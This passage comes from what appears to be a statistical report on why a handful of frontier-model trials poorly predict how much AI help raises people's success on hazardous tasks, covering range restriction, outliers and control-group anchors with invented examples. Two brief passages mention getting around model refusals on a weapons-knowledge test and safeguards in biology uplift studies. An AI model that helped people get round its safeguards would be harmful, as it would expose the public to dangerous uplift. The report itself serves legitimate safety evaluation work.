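The selection rule is partly known. Hong and colleagues explained why they chose their models, whereas most employers don't explain their selections. Other teams chose models for different reasons, such as testing their own company's latest release. Pooling these studies would repeat the mistake that Sackett and colleagues found in the hiring literature. They recommend sorting studies by how selection worked and correcting each group separately. With about five anchors, some groups would contain a single model, which is too few to calculate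 a correlation.

The reassurance about indirect selection doesn't apply to AI either. It depends on hiring methods correlating with one another at 0.50 or less, whereas benchmarks often correlate far more strongly with one another and with general capability. If evaluators took the top 30% of models on a measure that correlates at 0.90 with the benchmark, u would be 0.64, compared with 0.90 in the hiring example. Choosing models by general reputation could therefore narrow the range nearly as much as choosing them by benchmark score.

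AI evaluators can measure the full pool more easily than employers can. An employer that tests its current staff can't test the applicants it rejected years ago, but anyone can look up benchmark scores for models that have never been in a trial. However, evaluators haven't agreed on which models belong in the pool, and the table for Hunter's data shows how much that choice can matter. The number of models tested isn't enough to estimate u. If five models out of a hundred had been through trials, treating them as the top 5% would give a u of 0.37, which would be right only if evaluators had chosen them purely by score.

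AI anchor studies fall short of hiring studies most clearly in the number of cases. Even with 136 pilots, the corrected interval ran from 0.03 to 0.64. Hiring researchers can reduce chance errors by averaging hundreds of studies, each with many workers. An AI trial can include as many people, but it adds only one case if they all use the same model.

The pilot study also shows that checking for a straight line requires data from low scorers. Of the 442 men with stanines of 1 to 3, 4% graduated, compared with 27% of those with stanines of 4 to 6 and 57% of those with 7 to 9. The graduation rate rose a little more slowly at the bottom, where it was already close to zero, but the stanine was clearly useful across the whole range. The Air Forces could see this only because they had trained hundreds of men they expected to fail. The AI equivalent would be to give novices weak models that nobody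 expects to help them.

Thorndike's worry about changing standards also applies to AI trials, because tasks and participants change from one trial to the next. Giving comparable groups different models in the same trial would avoid this problem but would require more participants.

Following Sackett and colleagues' advice not to correct when in doubt would not solve the problem for AI. They recommend it where restriction is probably slight and the uncorrected figure is therefore only a little too low. Among frontier models restriction is probably severe, and the uncorrected correlation could be much too low. Leaving it uncorrected also isn't always cautious. A company that sees a low correlation might rightly decide not to use a poor benchmark score as proof of safety, but it might also ignore a high score that should have worried it.

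## Benchmark data on narrow and wide ranges of AI systems

Researchers who study hiring had to train hundreds of unpromising pilots to see how a test performs across its whole range. For AI models, anyone can use a public leaderboard to calculate the correlation between two benchmarks across thousands of them and then within a narrower group.

*BenchScope* analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks include MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. The rank correlation between scores on these two benchmarks is about +0.50 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 (95% interval −0.71 to −0.54) in a subset of 188 models.

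### Why MATH and MuSR change sign

The 188 models are the ones with public scores for every part of every benchmark. The group has a larger share of well-known models than the full leaderboard, although nobody chose them for high scores. It also leans towards large models, since 161 of the 188 have at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Ordinary shrinkage can't explain the change of sign. If someone had selected models by their MATH scores, a u of 0.3 would lower a correlation of 0.50 to 0.17, and even stricter selection would not take it below zero. The Case II correction can't restore the original sign. With a u of 0.5, it would change a correlation of −0.64 to −0.86.

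*BenchScope* first attributes the reversal to model size. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, so a mixture of small and large models shows a positive correlation. Among models of similar size, those better at MATH might be worse at MuSR. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses when the groups are pooled.

The paper's figures support only part of this explanation. For the 3,502 leaderboard models of known size, removing the effect of size lowers the correlation to +0.32, whereas a true Simpson's paradox would make it negative. In the subset, removing the effect of size leaves the correlation almost unchanged, at −0.63. The correlation was also positive in all seven groups the paper checked within the full leaderboard, one of which was all models with at least 30 billion parameters. Higher MATH scores therefore go with lower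 MuSR scores among the large models in this subset, but not among large models in general.

A later part of the paper adds training style and selection as possible causes. Models trained heavily for mathematics may have lost some of the skill that MuSR requires. Alternatively, models may become well known by being good at either mathematics or MuSR, which would work like choosing anchors on a mix of proxy and outcome. Nobody has tested either explanation. The interval around −0.64 is probably too narrow because some of the 188 models are related, but it would have to be much wider to include zero.

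All 15 pairs of benchmarks are positively correlated across the leaderboard, while six have clearly negative correlations in the subset. But the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro, which varied little between groups of models on the leaderboard, is 0.96 in the subset too. Selection lowered correlations most for pairs of benchmarks that measure different skills.

When a correlation reverses, the two benchmarks also can't be combined into one proxy that tracks both well. If two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, no positively weighted average of them can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. That limit is 0.87 for MATH and MuSR across the leaderboard, but only 0.42 in the subset.

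### Recent data on newer and stronger models

A correlation might also change because newer models differ from older ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They split the models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and repeated their nine main analyses in each group.

Eight of the nine results held in both the older and newer halves of the models. For example, capability benchmarks meant to measure different things, such as knowledge and reasoning, correlated as strongly as those meant to measure the same thing. Capability benchmarks also correlated more strongly with one another than safety benchmarks did, with a gap in average correlation of 0.21 among older models and 0.38 among newer ones. The ninth result had the same direction in both halves but was no longer statistically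 clear with half the models.

This is good evidence that the findings are not due to old, weak models. It is weaker evidence about range restriction, because developers still release small models alongside large ones, so release date is only a rough guide to capability. Several of the nine results also compare two average correlations, and a narrower range could lower both without changing which is larger.

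Frontier models span a very narrow range of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. In November 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on this scale. The frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so trials of all ten would have covered little more than four months of progress.

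Individual benchmarks can make that range look even narrower. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science, evaluates two Qwen models that scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials benchmark. Their scores on these harder problems differed by 18.7 points.

Agreement between rankings is hard to judge when they cover only a few models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked five models by how well they hold conversations in European languages, then compared that ranking with four others. It used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The values were 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00. Five models make only ten pairs, so the rankings agreed on eight, seven, six and five pairs, respectively. The paper rightly calls the values descriptive, since with five models only a perfect match or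 an exact reversal would be statistically significant.

Rankings can also be unstable away from the top. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, tested 15 models on summarising legal texts, using three versions of the instructions. Most changes of rank were in the middle, where scores were close together, while the best and worst groups stayed apart. If close scores alone can change a ranking, weak agreement among frontier models need not be due to anything specific to those models.

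### The dispute over high-scoring summaries

Researchers who build programs to summarise text debated this point several years ago. They score summaries with automatic metrics, which compare a program's summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-2, for example, counts the pairs of adjacent words the two share. Researchers had checked these metrics against human ratings of summaries from 2008 and 2009, but the programs had since become much better.

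Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, used a search algorithm to generate about 160,000 summaries, from random ones to nearly the best possible. The top group contained every summary that beat LexRank, an older program, on at least one of five metrics. Across the whole range, Kendall's τ between pairs of metrics ranged from 0.65 to 0.87. In the top group it ranged from −0.27 to 0.28 and was negative for six of the ten pairs.

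Peyrard concluded that the metrics disagree in the scoring range where modern systems operate, and called for human ratings of high-scoring summaries. Peyrard also considered whether a narrow range could explain the disagreement, but the width of the range seemed not to matter. The top group covered 38% of the scoring range, while the metrics agreed on the older human-rated summaries even though those covered only 35%.

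Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, tested that conclusion with bands of equal width. For each document, they divided the range of scores into a bottom, middle and top third, and calculated the agreement between six metrics within each third. They did this for the summaries from 2008 and 2009 (TAC) and for a newer collection of news articles (CNN/DailyMail). Averaging their figures over all 15 pairs of metrics gives:

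| Summaries compared | TAC | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Bottom third | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Middle third | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Top third | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Studies of top systems usually drop the weakest cases step by step and track how the correlation falls. The remaining cases are both better and closer together, so either change could explain the fall. Dividing the scores into three bands of equal width keeps the width the same and changes only the level. Bhandari and colleagues found low correlations in all three bands, as expected if narrowness were the cause. If metrics failed only on good summaries, the correlation would be low only in the top band. In the TAC data, the metrics agreed best in that band.

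Narrowness does not explain everything, however. In the CNN/DailyMail data, the metric JS-2 agreed noticeably less with several others at the top. Its τ with ROUGE-1 was 0.28 in the bottom third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.16 at the top. The averages in the table are probably too high, because they include only statistically significant correlations, which leaves out many values near zero.

The selection rule probably explains why Peyrard's correlations were so much lower. A summary that did badly on one metric could enter the top group only by doing well on another, so the rule pushed the correlations towards negative values. Bhandari and colleagues sorted summaries by their average score on all six metrics, which caused a milder version of this problem in all three bands. Two bands can also be equally wide while the scores in one are much more tightly clustered, so the standard deviation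 within each band is worth checking as well as its width.

An evaluator could run the same test on two AI benchmarks by comparing models that score 40 to 60 on one of them with models that score 80 to 100. *BenchScope* did something similar, but compared equal numbers of models instead of equal score ranges. It sorted the leaderboard by total score and estimated, for 500 models at a time, how many separate dimensions the six benchmarks measured. The estimate fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

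The paper suggests that leading developers train their models in more varied ways, so the strongest models differ from one another in more respects. That difference would be real, but the estimate depends on squared correlations, so it can't distinguish benchmarks whose scores rise together from benchmarks where one score rises as the other falls. Sorting models by total score also tends to produce such trade-offs, as selecting on any sum does.

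### One bad system can make a metric look good

At an annual machine translation competition, people rate the translations from each system, and the organisers check how well automatic metrics match those ratings. In 2019 the organisers found that for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between the metrics and the ratings fell as they dropped the weaker systems. With only the four best systems left, it was close to zero or negative.

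Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined those results. They kept the number of systems at four and moved the group up the ranking one place at a time. For German to English, the correlation between the metric BLEU and human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. The correlations were similarly unstable at every level of quality, and Mathur and colleagues concluded that there were too few systems to tell whether metrics become less reliable at the top.

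They also found that one or two unusually bad systems could dominate a correlation:

| Metric and languages | Number of systems | Correlation, all systems | Correlation without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-2, English to German | 22 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, English to German | 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| BLEU, English to Kazakh | 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| YiSi-2, Gujarati to English | 11 | −0.57 | 0.82 |
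| ESIM, Lithuanian to English | 11 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

YiSi-2 correctly gave a very bad German system a low score, which hid that its scores for the other systems were unrelated to the human ratings. For Gujarati, by contrast, removing a single system turned a negative correlation into a strong positive one.

Mathur and colleagues propose a rule for finding such systems. They take each system's distance from the median human rating and divide it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. Any system with a result above 2.5 is an outlier. The rule uses medians because an outlier would distort the mean and standard deviation. It doesn't use the metric's scores, because a system whose metric score is badly wrong is useful evidence against the metric. For the same reason, they advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

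The same thing could easily happen with AI anchors. Suppose that four frontier models score 84, 88, 92 and 96 on a benchmark and have uplifts of 44, 48, 48 and 44 points. The correlation is zero, but adding one weak model with a score of 10 and an uplift of 5 raises it to 0.99. The higher correlation is real evidence that the benchmark distinguishes a very weak model from a strong one, but not that it can rank the other four.

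### The best few systems, and systems that are close together

Dropping weaker systems can raise a correlation as well as lower it. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, collected human ratings for 25 strong summarisation systems, some that copy sentences from the article and some that write new ones. When the researchers mixed both types and kept only the best few, the correlations between automatic metrics and human ratings fell, and some became negative. Among the systems that copy sentences, the ROUGE metrics correlated better with the ratings as the group shrank. ROUGE-2 also stayed highly correlated with the ratings among the systems that write new sentences. The researchers did not test these results for significance because they had so few systems.

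This matters when pooling AI models from different developers, because a benchmark might rank one company's models correctly but fail to rank the best models from several companies. A regulator would usually need to compare the best models across companies.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked at pairs of systems instead of groups. They found that new summarisation systems typically beat older ones by about half a ROUGE-1 point, but the systems used to validate the metric often differed by five or more. When they kept only pairs within half a point of each other, Kendall's τ with human ratings fell from 0.45 to 0.08 in one data set and from 0.73 to 0 in the other. In the second data set, ROUGE-1 ordered about 87% of all pairs correctly but did no better than chance on the close ones.

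Part of the problem may be that there are too few human ratings to separate systems of similar quality, Deutsch and colleagues warn. They also caution that few pairs of systems are this close. They recommend reporting a metric's correlation separately for small and large score differences. For AI trials, this would mean reporting how often the higher-scoring model gave more uplift when the scores were, say, less than 5 points apart.

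In 2021 the translation competition's organisers switched to judging metrics mainly by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that a metric and the human raters put in the same order. In 2024 they adopted a version that also accounts for how certain each ordering is, so a near-tie no longer counts as simply right or wrong. An outlier affects pairwise accuracy much less than it affects an ordinary correlation. With 22 systems, it appears in only 21 of the 231 pairs, but with five AI anchors it would appear in four of the ten.

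Pairwise accuracy is less help with a narrow range, because easy pairs still raise the average and a group of similar systems has few of them. Another partial remedy, used in studies of AI benchmarks, is to leave out tests that can no longer separate models. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks on which the gap between the best and median models was less than 5% of the possible score range.

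### Checks against harder outcomes

Nearly all of these studies compare one easily obtained score with another, or with people's ratings of a text. They show how narrow ranges and outliers affect a correlation, but not how well any benchmark predicts harm. A few use outcomes that are harder to measure, but none of those outcomes measures harm either.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, explained 97%, but only about ten models had both results, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are easy to get with so few. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Another 20 benchmarks had fewer than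 five models in common with the time-horizon data, and an overlap this small is usual for uplift.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes how it operates. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes at companies, but leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73. The differences between models on the real changes were also not statistically significant as a whole (p = 0.07), so the ranking on those changes was uncertain. The result is still encouraging for cheap tests, and the benchmark ordered more pairs of models correctly than price (67%) or a popular leaderboard based on users' votes (60%).

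Benchmarks can rank models differently even when the models span a wide range. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared commonsense benchmarks with practical tasks, using models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Models typically moved six or seven places between the two rankings, and the top three were mostly different.

Refusals are another reason why strong models might really be different on tests of dangerous capabilities. When Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, and they counted refusals as wrong answers. A low score of this kind reflects refusals more than a lack of knowledge. If someone found a way around the refusals, the model could be far more helpful than its score suggests, and no correction for range restriction would reveal that.

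## Human trials of AI assistance with few models and with many

Benchmark data cover thousands of models but don't measure how much any of them helps people. Human trials do, but most cover only frontier models. A few researchers have instead randomly assigned people to models ranging from very weak to very strong. Their trials concern ordinary work and political persuasion, but they can test whether a weak link between capability and trial results among strong models reflects a narrow range of capability or a real lack of effect.

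### One anchor from 153 people

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices worked for eight weeks with harmless materials on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of the 153 participants, 76 had only the internet and 77 also had AI models. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

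Nine successes are too few to estimate the effect of AI help precisely. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 19% and 40%, so they also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. In that model, AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, although the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results.

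Participants could switch between models, so an evaluator who uses this trial as an anchor has to decide which benchmark score to pair with its result. OpenAI's models produced 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. The evaluator could use the best model's score or an average weighted by use. Hong and colleagues picked the models for their high biology scores, so these two options probably differ by only a few points. A gap that small would hardly matter if the other anchors were spread across the whole scale, but it could change the order of anchors that are all near the top.

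The trial can't provide a slope, because nobody assigned participants to particular models. People who were struggling may have switched models, so a comparison of ChatGPT users with Claude users would mix differences between the models and between the people. GPT-5 arrived partway through, but everyone in the AI group got it at once, after weeks of practice, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of practice. Hong and colleagues also blocked all other models to reduce "variations in the strength of treatment". Blocking them makes sense for measuring the average effect of strong AI help, but estimating a slope requires that variation.

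Rodriguez and colleagues describe two reactions to the result, and one anchor is compatible with both. Some people thought it confirmed that novices can't learn hands-on skills from text, which would mean that uplift will stay low however high the scores rise. Others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough, in which case uplift will increase with better models.

Forecasters predicted even this one point poorly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists, who forecast 30% and 40%, were further off than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), who forecast 8% and 16%. After learning the results, respondents expected 7% of an AI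 group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts imply a shallow upward slope, but they are based on one measured point and a lot of judgment.

### What the reanalysis adds

Rodriguez and colleagues examined in detail the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group did worse than the internet group. One step of that task, choosing which of the supplied materials to combine, needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

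However, many participants requested extra materials and, according to their notebooks, often used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Bad advice from the models partly caused the low overall result.

The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones with the right method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the hands-on work.

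The reanalysis provides another proxy, the accuracy of a model's advice. It is not a second anchor, because no novices worked in the laboratory with the 2026 models. Advice accuracy is closer to the outcome than a benchmark score is, but how much the newer models help in practice is still unknown.

It does give a reason to doubt that one line fits both generations. Some of the 2025 models already outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet the models often failed at this computer step. A newer model that succeeded at it could give much more uplift with only a slightly higher benchmark score. Two anchors a year apart would then suggest a very steep slope, even if uplift rose only gently with scores within each generation.

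### Similar models, different trials

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest ones. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.

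Participants could use several models at will, so this study also provides no slope. Its models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial. The uplift ratio was about 3.4 in one study and 1.4 in the other even though the models were similar, so differences in tasks and participants must account for most of the gap.

Comparing trials with different participants can even make newer models look less helpful. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone. That ratio of 1.7 is half the ratio Zhang and colleagues found with older models. But people who score 0.37 without AI can't improve by more than a factor of 2.7, whereas novices who start at 5% have much more room to improve. Plotting the two ratios against benchmark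 scores would give a negative slope that reflects who took part.

### Trials with a wide range of models

Three large research projects have avoided this problem by giving comparable people different models in the same trial. They use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a rough proxy for capability.

In the most recent trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts were given one of 13 models or no AI. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Merali (2024), an earlier paper with the same title, did the same with 300 professional translators and 13 models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 models,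 and measured in percentage points how far their opinions moved.

| Outcome | Change per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: time taken | −12.3% | p = 0.001 |
| Translation: grade | +0.25 | p < 0.001 |
| Office work: time taken | −6% | −16% to +6% |
| Office work: grade, people with AI | −0.03 | −0.33 to +0.27 |
| Office work: grade, AI alone | +0.51 | +0.20 to +0.82 |
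| Persuasion: all models | +1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Persuasion: models with the same further training | +1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Persuasion: models as companies released them | +0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

(The grades for office work cover only analysis and writing tasks.)

The translation experiment found a clear slope for both speed and quality. Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI became 21% faster for each tenfold increase in compute, while the others became only 5% faster.

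For office work, the slope relating compute to task time is too uncertain to treat as established. The paper's summary reports that a tenfold increase in compute cut task time by 6.3%, but the p-value is about 0.31, and the interval runs from a large time saving to a small loss.

The strongest models had an average grade above 6 out of 7 when they worked alone, but people who used AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong. People without AI averaged 3.52. Merali concludes that people improve the work of weak models and worsen the work of strong ones, bringing both closer to their own level.

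Range restriction can't explain this flat line, because the models' own grades ranged from below 4 to above 6. The interval allows a small positive slope but excludes any above 0.27 points, which is about half the slope for AI alone. The two slopes differ by about two and a half standard errors. These calculations treat every submission as independent even though many people shared a model, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

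An evaluator who had tested only the strongest of these models would also have found little connection between a model's strength and the quality of people's work. The narrow range would not have explained this, because testing weaker models would not have revealed a strong connection. Correcting for range restriction could have made the estimate worse by enlarging any small correlation that arose by chance. A weak correlation among frontier models is therefore not by itself evidence of range restriction.

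### Why the persuasion slopes differ

The persuasion results show a third possibility, that a real slope is hidden by differences in *post-training* (the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant) rather than by a narrow range. Among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained identically, persuasiveness rose clearly with compute. The slope was much smaller, and could be zero, among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

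The company models spanned a narrower range of compute, about 360-fold instead of about 5,000-fold, which helps explain why their slope is so uncertain. But choosing models by compute would not by itself flatten the slope, and the difference between the two slopes is statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues think differences in post-training are the likely reason. Two versions of GPT-4o with about the same compute moved opinions by 11.8 and 8.6 points, a gap as large as the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

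Post-training is one of the hidden variables that make indirect restriction hard to correct. Correcting only for the narrow range of compute would miss the main difference between the models. Most frontier anchors come from companies that each post-train differently, so the same problem probably affects biology trials.

Post-training also weakens inability arguments. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among replies from Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of the older GPT-4o. Judging the small model harmless from its compute alone would therefore have been a mistake once someone adapted it for persuasion.

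Testing a wide range of models can also reveal a curved relationship. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) tested short written messages by 24 models on 25,982 American adults. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank with size, and the paper predicted that persuasiveness would soon reach a ceiling. Trials of only the largest models would have found a weak link between size and persuasiveness. That would have been accurate for those models, but extending the nearly flat line to small models would have overestimated how persuasive they were. The later study found a steadier rise, but it measured conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same models.

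### From ordinary work to hazardous tasks

In biology, as in office work, people often fail to get the most out of a strong model. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.49 alone, but novices using AI averaged 0.25. On LAB-Bench the figures were 0.61 and 0.42. Zhang and colleagues found one clear exception, a set of very hard academic questions on which assisted novices scored 0.28 and the best model 0.21. However, a few participants had found some of those questions online.

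If users limit how much models help, uplift could stay flat while benchmark scores rise. But a flat trend in 2025 data might not last. People may learn to rely more on good models, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred to the models tended to do better. An AI agent that does most of the work itself would also remove much of the limit.

The size of a slope is harder to carry over from office tasks to laboratory work, partly because the tasks are so different. Most office tasks take less than an hour and produce a document, while laboratory work takes weeks and produces something physical. Merali found that AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps in other software. Newer models also brought clear time savings only on analysis and writing. Laboratory work is more like the multi-step tasks, so results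 from writing tasks may overstate how quickly uplift grows. However, participants had only a chat window with few tools, and current agents can carry out many of those steps themselves.

The users also differ. Professionals can spot a bad answer, but novices often can't, as Hong and colleagues point out. A more accurate model might therefore help novices more than it helps professionals, as it did for the slower translators. This would make the slope steeper for hazardous tasks than for office work.

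Small gains at each step of a long project can also compound into a large one. If AI multiplies the chance of success at each of three independent steps by 1.4, it multiplies the chance of completing all three by 2.7, or by 2.0 if it doesn't help with one of them. The laboratory trial found no such gain for its three core tasks, but nine successes are too few to rule one out.

Safeguards are another difference, since models rarely refuse to write a business report. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. So refusals may not have reduced uplift much in 2025, but newer models may have stricter safeguards.

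These differences don't all change the slope in the same direction, so an evaluator can't take a figure from translation or office work and adjust it for biology. The wide trials are more useful as warnings that the relationship could be flat or curved, or depend mainly on post-training, and that frontier anchors alone would not show which.

### The control group as a low anchor

Nearly every trial already includes a control group without AI. Counting this group as a very weak model would widen the range at no extra cost, but the group has no benchmark score. An evaluator could assign it 0 because there is no model, 25 because guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, or the score that novices get on the benchmark with a search engine, which might be 50 on an easy test.

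The choice has a large effect. Adding a control group with an uplift of zero to the four invented frontier models from the start, which scored between 84 and 96, gives:

| Score given to the control group | Correlation | Slope | Forecast uplift for a model scoring 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control group | 0.49 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 24 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 12 |

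The correlation is almost perfect whatever score the control group is given, because one distant point dominates it. The forecast for a weaker model falls from 30 points to 12. Giving the control group a score of 0 produces the right line here only because the line for the invented models happens to pass through zero.

The added point isn't really a measurement either, because uplift is the difference from the control group, which makes the control group's own uplift zero by definition. Including it means assuming that uplift disappears at whatever score the evaluator picked. Adding a control group for each of five pooled trials would be worse, because it would repeat that assumption five times and make five anchors look like ten.

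Merali's office experiment shows how much this can matter in real data. The analysis by compute left out people without AI and found no link between the model and the grade. Another analysis used the model's release date and treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It found that grades for analysis and writing rose by a highly significant 0.032 points for each month later the model was released.

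The control group could have produced nearly all of that slope. Suppose people with AI averaged 4.34 whichever model they had, and people without it averaged 3.52. If the models came out 20 months after ChatGPT on average, with a standard deviation of 8 months, a line fitted to both groups would rise by 0.029 points a month. Release date and compute are different proxies, so newer models may still have helped a little. But a slope that depends on the control group mostly shows that having AI is better than not having it.

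The finding that task time fell by 8% for each year of model progress also includes the control group in this way. Merali subtracts the estimated effect of compute from this 8% to find how much of the gain came from better algorithms. The compute estimate uses only people with AI, so the difference between the two figures is partly due to the control group.

A line drawn from the control group to the frontier models can also give wrong estimates for the models in between. In the office experiment, the line would run from 3.52 without AI to about 4.35 with the strongest models, and predict about 3.9 for a model halfway along. But people with weaker models did about as well as people with the strongest. In a biology trial, the same error would make weak models look safer than they are.

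The error can also go the other way, because a bad model can be worse than none, so the condition without AI does not necessarily belong at the bottom of the scale. In Merali's translation experiment, the average grade was 4.51 without AI and 4.71 with it, and rose by 0.25 for each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend is linear, a model with about a sixth of the typical compute would not improve grades at all, and smaller ones would lower them. The difference between 4.51 and 4.71 was not statistically significant, so the exact level of compute at which models stop helping is uncertain.

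Having the control group take the benchmark would at least replace a guess with a real score. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with only the internet scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test. But using a model that scores 5% is not the same as having no model, since the model may supply information the novice lacks or give confident wrong answers. Adding a group that uses a deliberately weak model would avoid this problem, because the model would have its own benchmark score and the trial would measure its uplift. The trial would still need the control group as the baseline for both models.

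## Applying the corrections to a handful of anchors

Suppose that evaluators have finished five trials, each with a different frontier model, and a developer now wants to argue that a weaker model is safe to release. The proxy is a benchmark score, and the outcome is the percentage of laboratory tasks that people complete with the model's help. All of these numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
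|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| Tasks completed (%) | 31 | 38 | 30 | 37 | 39 |

The developer treats 40% as the danger threshold, and the candidate model scores 62.

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.75 and a residual scatter of 4 points. The correlation is 0.57. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −1.25 to 2.75, so these trials can't show whether higher scores go with more or less help.

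### Correcting the correlation

The anchors' scores have a standard deviation of 3.2. To apply Case II, the evaluators also need the standard deviation of scores in the reference population, which they have to choose. Three plausible choices give:

| Assumed reference standard deviation | u | Corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.57 | −0.63 to 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.74 | −0.79 to 0.99 |
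| 10 | 0.32 | 0.91 | −0.93 to above 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.97 | −0.98 to above 0.99 |

A spread of 5 might describe recent models from the leading companies, and a spread of 20 might describe a whole leaderboard that includes many small models. Every row uses the same trials, so whichever spread the evaluators assume, the slope's interval still includes zero and the p-value for the link between score and outcome is still 0.32. A developer who picked the reference population after seeing the results could report a corrected correlation of 0.97 without making an arithmetic error.

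The *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the original data with replacement and measures how much the answer varies, can't give a reliable interval from five anchors. About one resample in ten contains only two different models and therefore has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Allen and Dunbar, in *Standard Errors of Correlations Adjusted for Incidental Selection*, tested the bootstrap on larger samples, comparing it with large-sample formulas for the Case III correction. The methods agreed closely with 500 selected cases. In one condition with 100 cases, drawn from the top tenth, they gave average standard errors of 0.22 to 0.23, although the actual standard deviation of the corrected correlations was 0.18. The discrepancies were larger with 50 cases.

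### A forecast for the weaker model

At a score of 62, the line predicts that people will complete 26% of the tasks, 14 points below the threshold. If the evaluators treated the line as known and allowed only for the scatter of 4 points, they would get a 95% range of 18% to 34%, and the candidate would look safe.

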